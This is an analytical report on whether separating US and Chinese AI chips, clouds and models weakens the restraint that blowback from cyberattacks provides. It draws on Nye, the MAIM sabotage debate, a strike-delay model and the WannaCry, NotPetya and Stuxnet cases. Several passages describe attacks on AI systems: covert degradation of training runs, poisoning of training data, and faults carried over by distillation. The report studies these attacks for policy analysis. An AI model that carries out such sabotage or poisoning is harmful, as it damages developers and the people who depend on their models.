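# Separate national AI chips, clouds and models, and blowback from cyberattacks

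## What blowback is and how an AI stack can be shared

Modern AI depends on a chain of specialized goods: chip factories, advanced chips, data centers, software, and trained models. The United States and China lead the world in AI, and for about two decades their technology companies drew on many of the same suppliers and much of the same code. For some years the two countries have been separating their supply chains, mostly for reasons of security and trade. A government that sabotages a rival's AI may also hurt its own companies, and how badly depends on what the two sides still share.

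If American operators disabled a Chinese data center used for AI, the harm to American companies would depend partly on what the building contained and whom it served. If it held Chinese chips, ran Chinese software and served only Chinese customers, it would be hard to name an American company that would suffer. But if the data center used American chips, their maker might lose a customer, or the payment for a half-delivered order. American start-ups that send queries to a model hosted there would find it offline. An American multinational might also be renting machines in the building. And if the operators did the damage by planting malicious code in a program that engineers in both countries use, the code could spread to computers in the United States. The same reasoning applies to a Chinese attack on an American data center, though the losers would be different.

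### Blowback and retaliation

Blowback is the damage an attack does to the attacker's own side without anyone striking back. Retaliation is the damage that the victim or its allies deliberately inflict in response. In everyday talk about foreign policy, "blowback" often includes retaliation, but the two need separate names here because a country can reduce one without reducing the other. If China ran its AI entirely on its own chips and software, an American attack on those systems might not harm American companies, but China could still retaliate with a cyberattack, a trade ban or a missile.

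Retaliation can take a different form from the attack that provoked it, such as a tariff or a ban on the attacker's products. It can be hard to distinguish from blowback. If Chinese firms stopped buying American equipment after an attack because they no longer trusted it, American sellers' losses would be blowback, since nobody had set out to punish them, but it would be retaliation if Beijing ordered the firms to stop buying. A victim can also publish the attacker's code so that everyone patches the flaw it exploited. This ruins an expensive weapon, and the victim can do it without knowing whose weapon it was.

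### Nye's account of entanglement

*Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), by the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye, is the best-known statement of the idea that blowback might prevent attacks. Nye describes four ways of preventing cyberattacks. Punishment threatens the attacker with retaliation. Denial means defending so well, or recovering so fast, that an attack looks futile. Entanglement means that a successful attack hurts the attacker as well as the victim. Norms damage an attacker's reputation if other states consider the attack out of bounds, as with attacks on civilian infrastructure in peacetime. Purists would reserve the word "deterrence" for the first one or two, but Nye regards this as mainly a semantic dispute. He cares whether a would-be attacker expects to lose more than it gains, whatever the source of the loss.

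He defines entanglement as interdependences that make a successful attack seriously harm both the attacker and the target at once. A state that benefits from the status quo may hold back even if the target has no defenses and nobody would retaliate, because it could lose those benefits.

Nye gives a real example from finance. In 2009 the People's Liberation Army wanted Beijing to sell part of its enormous dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank objected that this would cost China dearly, presumably because the sale would have lowered the value of the dollars it kept, and the government sided with the bank. This is a single case, and the army was proposing a peacetime gesture of displeasure, so we can't infer how the argument would have gone in a war. But officials did weigh the damage to their own country and let it decide the matter. The case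 also shows that one part of a state may want to attack while another would bear the losses. Nye suspects a similar divide between the Chinese army's cyber units and the country's economic ministries.

The second example is a hypothetical Chinese cyberattack that brings down the American power grid. It would do great harm to the American economy, and some of that harm would reach China because the two economies depend on each other. Nye adds that precise attacks on minor economic targets "might not produce much direct blowback in the absence of retaliation". This matters for data centers because an outage at just one may affect hardly anyone abroad, unless foreign companies rely on it, whereas a national blackout hurts customers, suppliers and lenders everywhere.

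Both examples rest on ties between two particular states. Nye distinguishes these ties from a more general stake in a working system. A country whose growth depends on the internet has reason to keep it stable and unified, whoever its enemies are. For example, if China sabotaged a network in a country with which it hardly trades, it would lose almost nothing through its ties to that country, but it would still lose something if the attack damaged protocols or cables that its own exporters use.

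Entanglement has a practical advantage over punishment because blowback doesn't depend on identifying the attacker. If a power cut at American warehouses reduces Chinese exports, China loses those sales whether or not the US government ever learns who cut the power. To punish an attacker, the victim has to know who it was, and finding out can take years. When hackers stole 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia, but the US Justice Department later identified a criminal gang. Norms also require at least some attribution, because nobody can shame an unknown attacker.

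A tie restrains an attacker only if the attacker knows about it beforehand. Unexpected damage is still blowback, but it doesn't restrain the attacker. Some of Nye's critics cite the First World War as evidence that trade does not keep the peace. Nye replies that most European leaders in 1914 expected a short war with limited losses, and that the emperors would hardly have chosen it had they foreseen losing their thrones. Robert Jervis, another scholar of deterrence, wrote of "self-deterrence", in which a state frightens itself with dangers that do not exist. Nye thinks the fear can just as well be accurate. Both points are fair, but in the first Nye concedes a good deal, because it means entanglement can fail when leaders misjudge what they stand to lose. Few leaders have a map of their own companies' dependence on a rival's servers.

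Nye treats North Korea as an exception because it has so little to do with the world economy that damage to that economy might barely hurt it. He also quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who worried less about China wrecking American infrastructure than about "renegade lower-tier nation-states that have nothing to lose". The exception suggests what could happen under decoupling, the reduction of technological and commercial ties between two countries, by policy or by choice. A China with its own chips and models would still trade with the world on a vast scale, unlike North Korea, but it might come to resemble North Korea in having little to lose from attacks on AI.

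### The layers of an AI stack

Stanford FSI's *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* lists internet protocols, hardware design and manufacturing, software, services and standards among the things that have crossed the border between the United States and China to varying degrees. For AI, the shared goods can be sorted into layers, together called the AI stack: chip factories, chips, data centers and cloud services, software, and models. Countries share each layer in a different way, so the route by which damage from a cyberattack could return to the attacker's country also differs by layer.

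The bottom layer of the stack is chip manufacturing. Many companies that design AI chips send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China. Two countries share this layer if their chips are made on the same production lines, or if their separate foundries buy machines and chemicals from the same few suppliers. An attack on the shared foundry or supplier would then leave both countries short of chips, while an attack on a data center would not affect the factory.

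Most AI computation runs on accelerators, which are chips specialized for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. Each accelerator sits beside high-bandwidth memory, a type of stacked memory it needs to run large models efficiently. Two countries can share chips by using the same product or by one selling to the other. Using the same product creates little exposure to physical sabotage, because destroying chips in one city does not damage identical chips in another. It does expose both countries to the same flaws. If an attacker disables an accelerator through a defect in its built-in code, the same technique will work on the attacker's own accelerators once someone else learns it. Selling chips creates a financial tie, but the seller may either lose a customer after an attack or receive an order for replacements, if export controls (government rules that forbid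 or license sales to certain foreign buyers) allow it to fill one.

Sharing is most direct in data centers, where a cloud company rents out computing by the hour and customers from several countries may have work running in the same hall. Anyone whose work runs in the same data center or cloud as the target's is a co-tenant. An attack that cuts a data center's power or cooling also stops the work of the co-tenants there, whatever country they are from. The harm to them depends on what they were doing. A company in the middle of a training run, the weeks or months of computation that set a model's parameters, could lose computing time it had paid for, whereas a company with spare capacity elsewhere might only have to move its work.

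Software differs from this hardware because it is easy to copy. Operating systems, drivers and programming libraries sit between the chip and the model, and engineers in rival countries often download the same ones because they are free. A saboteur who slips a harmful change into such a library may reach every machine that installs the next update, including machines in the saboteur's own country. But breaking into one company's network and deleting its files does not spread damage through shared software, even if both sides run identical programs. Shared software therefore causes blowback only with some methods of attack, and the attacker can choose the method.

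Models are the top layer of the stack. Companies in one country may use a model trained by a company in the other, and the effect of an attack depends on how they use it. If they reach the model over the internet, they lose the service when the developer's data center fails. If it is an open-weight model, whose developer has published the learned parameters for anyone to download, their own copies keep running after the developer's machines fail. Corruption can also spread between the two countries' models, though more slowly. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, and developers in both countries collect much of their text from the same public web. A fault may also carry over from one model to another through distillation, in which one model is trained on the other's outputs.

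At every layer, an attacker that sells to the victim risks losing revenue, while one that buys from the victim risks losing its own supply, which may be harder to replace. So two countries can share much of a layer even though only one of them has much to fear from its destruction.

### The thesis that separation removes restraint

Thomas Reinhold (2024), a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, argues in a German-language policy paper that decoupling makes serious cyberattacks more likely. He focuses on the internet in China and Russia and describes a two-step process. First, a state replaces globally administered services on its territory with national ones. China has built its own systems for directing traffic and looking up internet addresses, and Russia has worked more urgently on an independent network, RuNet, since its invasion of Ukraine brought sanctions. Second, the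 state can replace the global technical rules inside its network with its own. Reinhold thinks "segments" detached from the global system could emerge this way within one or two decades.

This looks like an improvement from inside a segment, because failures elsewhere no longer reach it, but Reinhold worries that it also removes a reason for restraint. Until now, harmful activity online could quickly hurt whoever started it, so states had a reason to avoid weapons that might spread unpredictably and to tailor those they did use. A state whose systems are separate from everyone else's no longer has to fear this. Once it hardly depends on the world's shared infrastructure, it may even come to see that infrastructure as a target. Reinhold gives the example of undersea cables, about 80 percent of which he says lie too deep to protect directly.

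The argument combines two separate restraints. One is the fear that a weapon will spread to the attacker's own machines. The other is the loss the attacker would suffer if a system it uses stopped working, which is the general stake Nye describes. A country could escape the first by running different software and still be fully exposed to the second. Reinhold reasons from incentives and offers no case in which a state attacked because it had decoupled, so his thesis is best read as a prediction. Mayer and Nock (2024) raise a related concern in *Digital fragmentations, technological sovereignty and new perspectives on the global digital political economy*. They write that rivalry between the United States and China could split global networks, including financial ones, and that fragmented regulation affects public goods that countries provide together, such as cybersecurity.

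Governments still have reasons to separate their AI stacks. A tie that restrains an attacker can also be used as a weapon, as the Munich Security Conference observes about Russia's attempt to use Europe's dependence on Russian energy for blackmail. A government that fears such pressure will want fewer ties, even if each one also gave its rival a reason not to attack.

Applying the thesis to AI takes some care because Reinhold's segments are networks, where a fault can spread through the connections. Most of an AI stack is equipment whose failure doesn't spread that way, and damage to it reaches the attacker's country through contracts, rented machines and shared code. It is therefore hard to tell from the amount of decoupling how much restraint it removes. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) complained that American advocates of "partial" separation rarely specify whether they mean to cut 15 percent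 of technological ties or 85 percent, or which technologies they would separate. For blowback, the choice of technologies matters more than the percentage. A country could replace nearly all its foreign chips and still have companies renting space in a building its own cyber operators plan to disable.

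## What an attacker gains from sabotaging AI, and what it loses at home

Blowback can only restrain a government that has some reason to attack. With AI, the usual reason is to delay a rival. A state might set the rival back by months or years, and perhaps catch up, by spoiling its training runs or wrecking its data centers. Losses to a few of the attacker's own companies are unlikely to stop it if it expects to gain a great deal from the delay. If it expects to gain little, it may not attack even when its own companies would be unharmed.

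### From spoiled training runs to missiles

Most of the debate about sabotaging AI responds to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They write about superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They predict that if one state aggressively tries to dominate AI alone, its rivals will sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

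Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe the options as a ladder. The first rung is spying to find out what the rival is building. The second is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. The third is overt cyberattacks, which disable the equipment that keeps a data center running and which the victim notices at once. The fourth is physical attacks on data centers, which they think are probably unnecessary, and the last is broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds assassinations of researchers and nuclear detonations, and thinks China would be far less likely to use the severe options than the mild ones.

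Forms of sabotage differ in how long they delay a developer and how much trouble they cause. A hidden fault in a training run is hard to trace and may hurt only one developer. But developers save copies of a model as they train it, so once they notice the fault, they can return to a copy saved before it and lose only the work done since. Destroying the data center with a missile would set them back further, but the attacker could hardly hide the launch, and every other tenant would suffer too.

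### Why a state might want the delay

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the MAIM argument into three claims, taking the United States as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The second is that, if China expects this, it will attack American AI development to prevent it. The third is that the United States will respond to an attack by backing down rather than risk a world war. The roles could be reversed, and Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it has no other way to compete in AI.

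The first claim depends on what a state could do with a large lead in AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses the fear that powerful AI would give a country a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every domain indefinitely. Other governments might expect the leader to use this advantage to threaten their countries' survival. The leader could promise not to, but Delaney doubts that a promise made beforehand would bind it once nobody could pressure it.

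Chinese leaders may not currently see things this way. According to Lawfare, it is debatable whether Xi Jinping believes that AI as capable as humans is imminent. But fast progress in American laboratories, continued export controls on chips and heated rhetoric in Washington could change his mind, and Beijing might then look for ways to slow American AI, just as Washington has tried to slow China's. Export controls can therefore make an attack more attractive in two ways. They push China to build its own AI stack, which reduces the blowback it would suffer, and they may also convince Beijing that it has more to gain from attacking.

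Delaney gives the three claims probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the earlier ones hold, which makes the whole sequence about 25 percent likely. The first two matter most for blowback because they cover the decision to attack, and their combined probability is about 42 percent. Delaney counts the second claim as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months, so this figure leaves out weaker attacks. These are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that sabotage is plausible and far from certain.

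### Objections to the argument

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner of an AI race could dominate everyone else. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, gives two reasons for doubt. China could probably steal the finished model and stay competitive, and a country that is behind in AI could probably still protect its nuclear weapons well enough to strike back. Delaney makes the same point about nuclear weapons, but replies that China might lack the computing power to compete even with a stolen model. Both objections reduce what a saboteur stands to gain, though perhaps not what it expects to gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves list preventive war as a danger if nations merely believe that advanced AI would bring domination.

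*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that the "red lines" for AI development are unclear and hard to monitor. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a country can enlarge its training runs a little at a time and never give its rival an obvious moment to intervene. Delaney replies that unclear red lines can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet near NATO territory would have to do before NATO shot it down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if it were sure of getting away with everything. Small attacks can also show where the limits are before anyone resorts to large ones.

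A saboteur also needs to see what its rival is doing, which is the subject of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that a standoff based on sabotage stays stable only if states can see into each other's AI projects and easily disrupt them. They think both conditions will probably hold as long as leading models need many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for a rival state to monitor and disrupt the projects. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high.

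The main reason to doubt that China would attack is that this risk would make it fear escalation. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate if attacked. Under MAIM, AI Frontiers points out, a state threatens a preventive attack, so it has to worry about retaliation from a victim whose weapons still work. Delaney observes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict, and that physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms. The usual answer is that a state could begin with cyberattacks, which governments already treat as normal, and leave time for negotiation. The least escalatory attacks are therefore the most plausible, but they may delay a rival's AI project only briefly.

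A reader of *on the rationality of deterring asi*, Hendrycks's post about *Superintelligence Strategy*, complained that the paper presents what it advocates as inevitable, which might make it a self-fulfilling prophecy. The complaint is fair because the paper both predicts sabotage and recommends strengthening the threat of it. One can accept the prediction without the recommendation, and only the prediction matters for estimating how much blowback restrains attackers.

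### How much delay physical destruction would buy

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?* (2026) uses a quantitative model to estimate how long an attacker could hold back a rival by destroying its computing power with physical strikes, not cyberattacks. Its author, whom Delaney mentored, first chooses a level of AI the attacker wants to prevent, such as superintelligence, and sets the amount of effective computing needed to reach it. Effective computing accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips, so if a new method halves the calculations a model needs, each chip counts as two.

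The author then projects how much computing the United States and China will have. The forecast of global growth comes from the researcher Romeo Dean, and the distribution among data centers comes from records kept by the research group Epoch AI. Those records are thin on China, so the author uses other estimates, which put China's share of the world's AI computing at about 14 percent. The author assumes that this share will fall to 9 percent by the time of an attack as China loses some of its imported, smuggled and rented chips. The projection also includes a component from the AI Futures Project for how extra computing speeds up research on algorithms. A strike removes computing from the projection, and the delay is how much later the country reaches the chosen level as a result.

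The scenarios fall into three groups. In a minimal strike, the attacker hits either the largest data centers or the factories that supply their chips. A medium strike hits both. In a maximal strike, the attacker destroys 90 percent of the rival's computing at the start and then 90 percent of whatever the rival adds each month.

Destroying data centers alone achieves little, because each year's new chips provide more computing than the last year's. Even a loss of 90 percent of a country's computing soon becomes a small share of what it would have had. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 units of computing and that its total triples every year, to 300 after one year and 900 after two. An attacker destroys 90 of the first 100 units but leaves the chip factories alone, so they still deliver 200 new units in the first year and 600 in the second. The country has 210 units after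 one year, 30 percent less than it would have had, and 810 after two years, 10 percent less.

Attacking the chip factories works better than attacking data centers because it stops new units from being made. If the factories in this example had stopped at the start, the country would still have 100 units after two years instead of 900. The model's author estimates that fewer than about ten plants in the world make and package the most advanced chips, and that losing them would probably eliminate over 90 percent of future computing for years. The longest delay from such an attack is nearly ten times the longest delay from attacking data centers. But the attack does the most harm early, when governments have little evidence that AI is dangerous enough to justify it. By the time they have that evidence, the rival may have installed most of the chips it needs.

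Hitting both kinds of target adds little to the maximum delay, but it keeps the attack useful for longer, since a country that has lost its installed chips depends more on new ones. Maximal strikes delay the victim much more, but the attacker would have to keep bombing, which would make the war harder to end.

The victim can recover much of the loss by pooling its remaining computing power. AI companies use a large part of theirs to serve customers, and many data centers belong to firms that aren't developing the most advanced AI. In the model, the government gives the leading AI company 90% of both the surviving computing power and any built later, and the company spends all of it on research and development. This almost cancels the delay from a medium strike. After a strike on the factories alone, the leading company could end up with more computing power than if nobody had attacked.

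China may not be able to use this remedy. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that China will gather its chips into huge clusters anyway, so that at least one of its laboratories can nearly match the American ones. If China has already pooled its computing, it can't gain much by doing so after an attack, and the attacker would find more of its chips in fewer places.

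The author estimates the delay at roughly one to five years, and at no more than three if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence. To cause this delay, the attacker would have to hit several dozen sites in a country with nuclear weapons. The author considers this difficult for the United States and almost infeasible for China, which would have to hit more targets with less ability to reach them and would damage its own chip supply. The estimates assume that the victim keeps building at the planned pace. But private investors might refuse to pay for data centers that an enemy could bomb, and the delay would then be longer unless the government paid instead.

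These numbers don't carry over directly to cyberattacks. A cyberattack usually puts machines out of service without destroying them, and engineers can often restore them. If permanently losing most of a country's chips makes little difference after a few years, a temporary outage should matter even less, unless the attacker can repeat it. Repeating it is hard because victims repair the flaw that the attacker used. Unlike a missile, however, a cyberattack can make the victim suspect that someone has tampered with its AI models. The victim may then not dare to use them for military purposes, even if they work. The model's author concedes that nobody knows how well cyberattacks would deter a rival, so the gain is least certain for cyberattacks, the most plausible kind of sabotage.

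### The Maryland and Sandia model

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) covers more kinds of target but does not estimate any delays. Timothy Clancy works at the University of Maryland and Asmeret Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. Their model is a set of diagrams showing which quantities increase or reduce others. As a country develops more AI, it needs more accelerators, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. A shortage of any one of them can stop the growth, and some take longer to expand than others. A country with plenty of accelerators may lack the power or cooling to use them.

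This suggests that a saboteur would look for the input its rival is shortest of or would take longest to replace. The denial model includes only the chips an attacker destroys, but cutting off electricity would idle chips without destroying them. Which method would delay the victim longer depends on how quickly it could restore each input, and Clancy and Naugle leave such figures to a later, quantitative version. They also leave out poisoned training data and tampering with the chip supply.

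Their diagrams allow a country to use foreign models and data centers as well as its own. If the foreign supplier is also the adversary, a country that attacks it cuts off part of its own supply. Clancy and Naugle propose to measure AI sovereignty partly as the share of a country's computing that comes from its own sources. A country with a share of 100 percent would lose no computing by attacking a foreign data center, though its companies might lose sales. For a country with a share of 70 percent, the loss would depend on who supplied the other 30 percent. If an ally supplied it, the country might lose no computing by attacking its rival.

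Clancy and Naugle report that Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026, that debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, and that the damage caused outages in the region. Iran later threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate data center in the Emirates but did not do so. American sanctions prevent most Iranian companies from doing business with Amazon, so Iran presumably had little of its own to lose in those data centers. This is a single wartime case, and the attacks may have had nothing to do with delaying AI. Still, the case is consistent with Nye's account of entanglement, since Iran had few ties to its target.

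### A rule for deciding whether to attack

The gains and losses can be put into a simple rule. A government that weighs them coolly will attack if

B > C + pR + S

B is the value of the delay the attacker expects, already reduced for the chance that the operation fails. C is the cost of the operation, including any secret software flaw that the attacker uses up. The chance that the victim identifies the attacker is p, and R is the harm that retaliation would then do. S is the total blowback across the layers of the AI stack. Only R is multiplied by p, because blowback doesn't depend on whether the victim identifies the attacker.

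The numbers in this example are invented and all measure value to the attacker on one scale. The attacker gains 10 from the delay, loses 1 carrying out the operation, and has a 30 percent chance of losing another 20 to retaliation.

| Situation | B | C | pR | S | Net gain | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared AI stack | 10 | 1 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 5 | −2 | No |
| Mostly separate stack | 10 | 1 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 2 | +1 | Yes |
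| Mostly separate stack, retaliation twice as severe | 10 | 1 | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | 2 | −5 | No |

In the first two rows, decoupling reduces blowback from 5 to 2, so an attack that would have been a mistake becomes worthwhile. In the third row, the victim has made its retaliation twice as severe, which more than makes up for the lost blowback.

The decision changed because the attack's value before blowback, 10 − 1 − 6 = 3, lies between the old blowback of 5 and the new blowback of 2. If the delay had been worth 30, the government would have attacked in either case. If it had been worth 6, the government would have held back even without blowback, since 6 − 1 − 6 = −1. So decoupling changes the decision only when the attack's value before blowback falls between the old and new values of S.

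Adding up S by layer shows which ties matter. Suppose the target is a data center and S is 5: 2 for lost chip sales, 1.5 for the attacker's own companies renting machines there, 1 for the risk that malicious code spreads through shared software, and 0.5 for lost access to models. Chip factories add nothing because the attack doesn't touch them. If the two countries then stop trading chips and most of the companies move their work elsewhere, the first item might fall to 0 and the second to 0.5. S would then be 2, as in the table, with half of it coming from shared software, which the decoupling did not affect.

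*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a similar calculation for a nuclear first strike. The strike has a probability π of disarming the enemy and winning a prize. If it fails, the attacker suffers destruction D, and there is a fixed cost I in either case. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

With π at 0.5, I at 1 and D at 20, the prize must be worth more than 22. If D doubles to 40, the prize must be worth more than 42. If D stays at 20 but the chance of success drops to 0.1, it must be worth more than 190. The formula doesn't include blowback, so a credible threat of retaliation can deter an attack even without it.

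The same paper argues that this logic fails in a race to human-level AI, because the winner would dominate the loser so completely that the loser could not strike back. That may be true of the winner, but a saboteur's victim can still retaliate with missiles, hackers and trade sanctions. R in the rule above therefore remains large as long as neither side has won.

Deterrence depends on how much retaliation the attacker expects, and governments can influence that expectation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear American posture toward attacks on its AI systems a significant gap. It recommends credible commitments to particular responses, such as economic sanctions, with a detailed classified plan and a shorter, vaguer public statement. If China doubted that the United States would respond to a cyberattack on a data center, R would be small in China's calculation even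 if the United States could retaliate severely.

Blowback is likely to restrain a government less during a war than in peacetime. Once two countries are fighting, an attack on a data center may add little to the retaliation the attacker already faces. And if the two countries have stopped trading with each other, the attacker has already lost many of the sales and services that made up S. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

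### Whose companies, and which target

S is different for each country. Suppose Chinese developers rent machines in an American data center, but no American company rents any in China. A Chinese attack on the American data center would interrupt Chinese work, while an American attack on a Chinese one would interrupt no American work. With the other numbers as before, S might be 5 for China and 2 for the United States, so the United States would attack and China would not. If the Chinese developers moved out and China's S fell to 2, China would attack too. The American decision would stay the same, even though the countries had become more separate. A single figure for how far the two countries have decoupled therefore can't show whose restraint has weakened.

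The choice of target can matter more than the countries' general relationship, as Nye's remark about minor economic targets suggests. Even if two countries trade hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of goods a year, a hidden fault in a training run that one company does on its own machines might harm nobody in the attacker's country. S would then be close to zero before any decoupling, so decoupling could hardly lower it.

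S also depends on the design of data centers. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM should want data centers built far from military and civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. A remote site built only for training would probably also have few foreign customers, so attacking it would cause less blowback even if the two countries shared everything else.

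Such narrow attacks may not delay a country's AI by much, because its other developers carry on. To delay it by years, the attacker would have to hit dozens of sites or the factories that supply them. The attacker's own companies would then be more likely to suffer, but their losses would be small compared with the damage from a war with a nuclear power, which the attacker would also risk. Blowback is most likely to change the attacker's decision about medium-sized attacks, such as a cyberattack that takes a large cloud company offline for a week. Such an attack can harm many foreign customers without giving the victim an obvious reason to go to war.

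## How damage spreads through shared software

A cyberattack on a cloud company can hurt people who have never been its customers if the attackers' code spreads beyond its network. The code can damage the attackers' own country only if computers there run a product with the flaw it exploits and the code can reach them. It may copy itself from machine to machine, or arrive in an update that both countries install. Someone else may also obtain the code and reuse it in another attack, perhaps years later.

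A rough formula for the loss is

L = N × v × r × d

N is the number of computers on the attacker's side, v is the share of them that run the vulnerable product, r is the chance that the code reaches one of those, and d is the average damage it does there. As an invented example, suppose the attacking country has 10 million computers and half run the product. If the code reaches 2 percent of those and does $1,000 of damage to each, the country loses $100 million. If most users switch to another product and only 5 percent of the country's computers still run the vulnerable one, the loss falls to $10 million. This loss is one part of S, the total blowback in the rule for deciding whether to attack.

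An attacker can also reduce the loss without decoupling. A worm, which is malware that spreads by itself, infects whatever vulnerable machine it finds, and its sender has little control over where it goes. But a programmer can make the worm check each machine's configuration and do nothing unless it matches the target's. Such a worm may still spread around the world, but d is close to zero everywhere except at the target. The attacker could also patch the flaw on its own side beforehand. That works for a few government networks, but a government can hardly send a patch to every company in the country without revealing the flaw to its enemy.

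### WannaCry, NotPetya and Stuxnet

WannaCry was a worm that locked the files on Windows computers and demanded a ransom. It appeared on May 12, 2017, and infected over 230,000 computers in 99 countries within a day, according to Global Voices' *Why is China Home to Half of the Computers Infected With WannaCry* (2017). The total later passed 300,000 computers in 150 countries. CCDCOE's *WannaCry (2017)*, an entry in a legal database run by a NATO-affiliated research center, lists Britain's National Health Service, the French carmaker Renault, the American delivery company FedEx and Russia's Interior Ministry among the victims. A US Justice Department official quoted in SC Magazine's *Justice Dept. charges North Korea spy in Sony, WannaCry attacks* put the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars, if not billions.

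The United States blamed North Korea for the worm. No North Korean losses have come to light, and a country with so few computers online had little to lose. But China, its main trading partner, did suffer. China's national computer emergency center found that, two days after the worm appeared, half of the infected internet addresses were Chinese. In *30,000 Chinese organizations and government depts. hit by 'WannaCry'*, He and Zhao (2017) reported for Chinese state television that nearly 30,000 Chinese institutions had infections and that customers at about 20,000 PetroChina filling stations couldn't pay by card or phone. In December 2017 a White House adviser said that North Korean hackers had still been infecting computers the week before, according to The Washington Times (2017). North Korea behaved as Nye's exception would lead one to expect, and the harm to China apparently did not restrain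 it either.

WannaCry reached the United States using EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) is believed to have developed to exploit a Windows flaw. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had stolen and published the agency's tools. The Christian Science Monitor's *North Korea is blamed for global ransomware attack* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared this to a theft of Tomahawk missiles and argued that intelligence agencies should disclose such flaws instead of hoarding them. The NSA did not launch WannaCry, so the losses at FedEx were not blowback from an American attack. But any attack can lead to similar reuse, because the victim and anyone else who finds the code can learn from it.

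Six weeks later Russia's military also used EternalBlue, in malware called NotPetya that looked like ransomware but was meant to disrupt Ukraine, where it began. It spread to Germany, Italy, Poland, Britain, the United States and Russia, according to ITPro's *NotPetya ransomware* (2018). The Danish shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, and the White House put the worldwide damage in the billions. Still, the security company ESET estimated that about 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018).

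NotPetya also hurt the attacker's own side. Fortune (2017) listed the metal producer Evraz among several companies that reported an attack that day, though it wasn't yet clear that all of them had the same virus. The Washington Times (2018) later named the oil company Rosneft among those whose systems NotPetya reached. Neither company is known to have lost nearly as much as Maersk. Apart from the damage done by the malware itself, the United States retaliated in June 2018 by imposing sanctions on five Russian firms and three of their executives, partly because of NotPetya.

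Russia continued its disruptive cyberattacks despite losses at two large companies. Just before its troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its operators disrupted the Viasat satellite network. As the war went on, they concentrated more on public services and energy utilities, according to a Carnegie Endowment paper. They may have taken more care over how their code spread, but their choice of targets doesn't show whether they did.

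Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, spread widely but damaged only a narrow set of targets. Observers generally believe that the United States and Israel built it to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment, though neither has officially acknowledged this. According to Computer Weekly's *Stuxnet hit Chevron’s systems, the energy giant admits*, its designers meant it to act only on the particular Siemens controllers that ran Iran's centrifuges. It still spread back to one of the suspected attackers' own countries, where it infected the oil company Chevron. Rozenshtein (2012), in *Stuxnet Infected Chevron*, notes that it got past the company's security but apparently did no damage beyond the trouble of removing it. A Chevron manager doubted that the American government had realized how far the virus had spread, and predicted that its drawbacks would far outweigh what it had achieved. Because the operation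 remains officially secret, nobody outside government can say whether the infection at Chevron changed later operations.

All three attacks went ahead. If a government had cancelled an attack for fear of harming its own companies, the public would probably never have heard of it. The cases therefore show that the risk of blowback doesn't always deter an attacker, but not how often it does. Only one of the three attacks, NotPetya, harmed the attacking state's own companies, and the damage there was small.

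### What the CrowdStrike outage revealed

On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That was nearly 1 percent of all Microsoft systems (Nadeau, *Recent CrowdStrike outage*), but it disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centers in many countries. CrowdStrike's chief executive said at once that it was "not a security incident or cyberattack" (Fortune, 2024). The accident is informative because China used Windows as heavily as the rest of the world but hardly used CrowdStrike.

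Sharing an operating system is not enough to share its failures, as China's experience shows. Windows ran on about 87 percent of the personal computers shipped in mainland China in 2023, compared with 79 percent elsewhere in early 2024, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. Yet Beijing's airports, China's three largest airlines, ride-hailing and online shopping all ran normally during the outage. An analyst at the research firm Gartner said that only some foreign companies in China had trouble. BBC's *How China swerved worst of global tech meltdown* mentions guests who couldn't check in at Sheraton, Marriott and Hyatt hotels, and disruption to some services at Hong Kong's airport.

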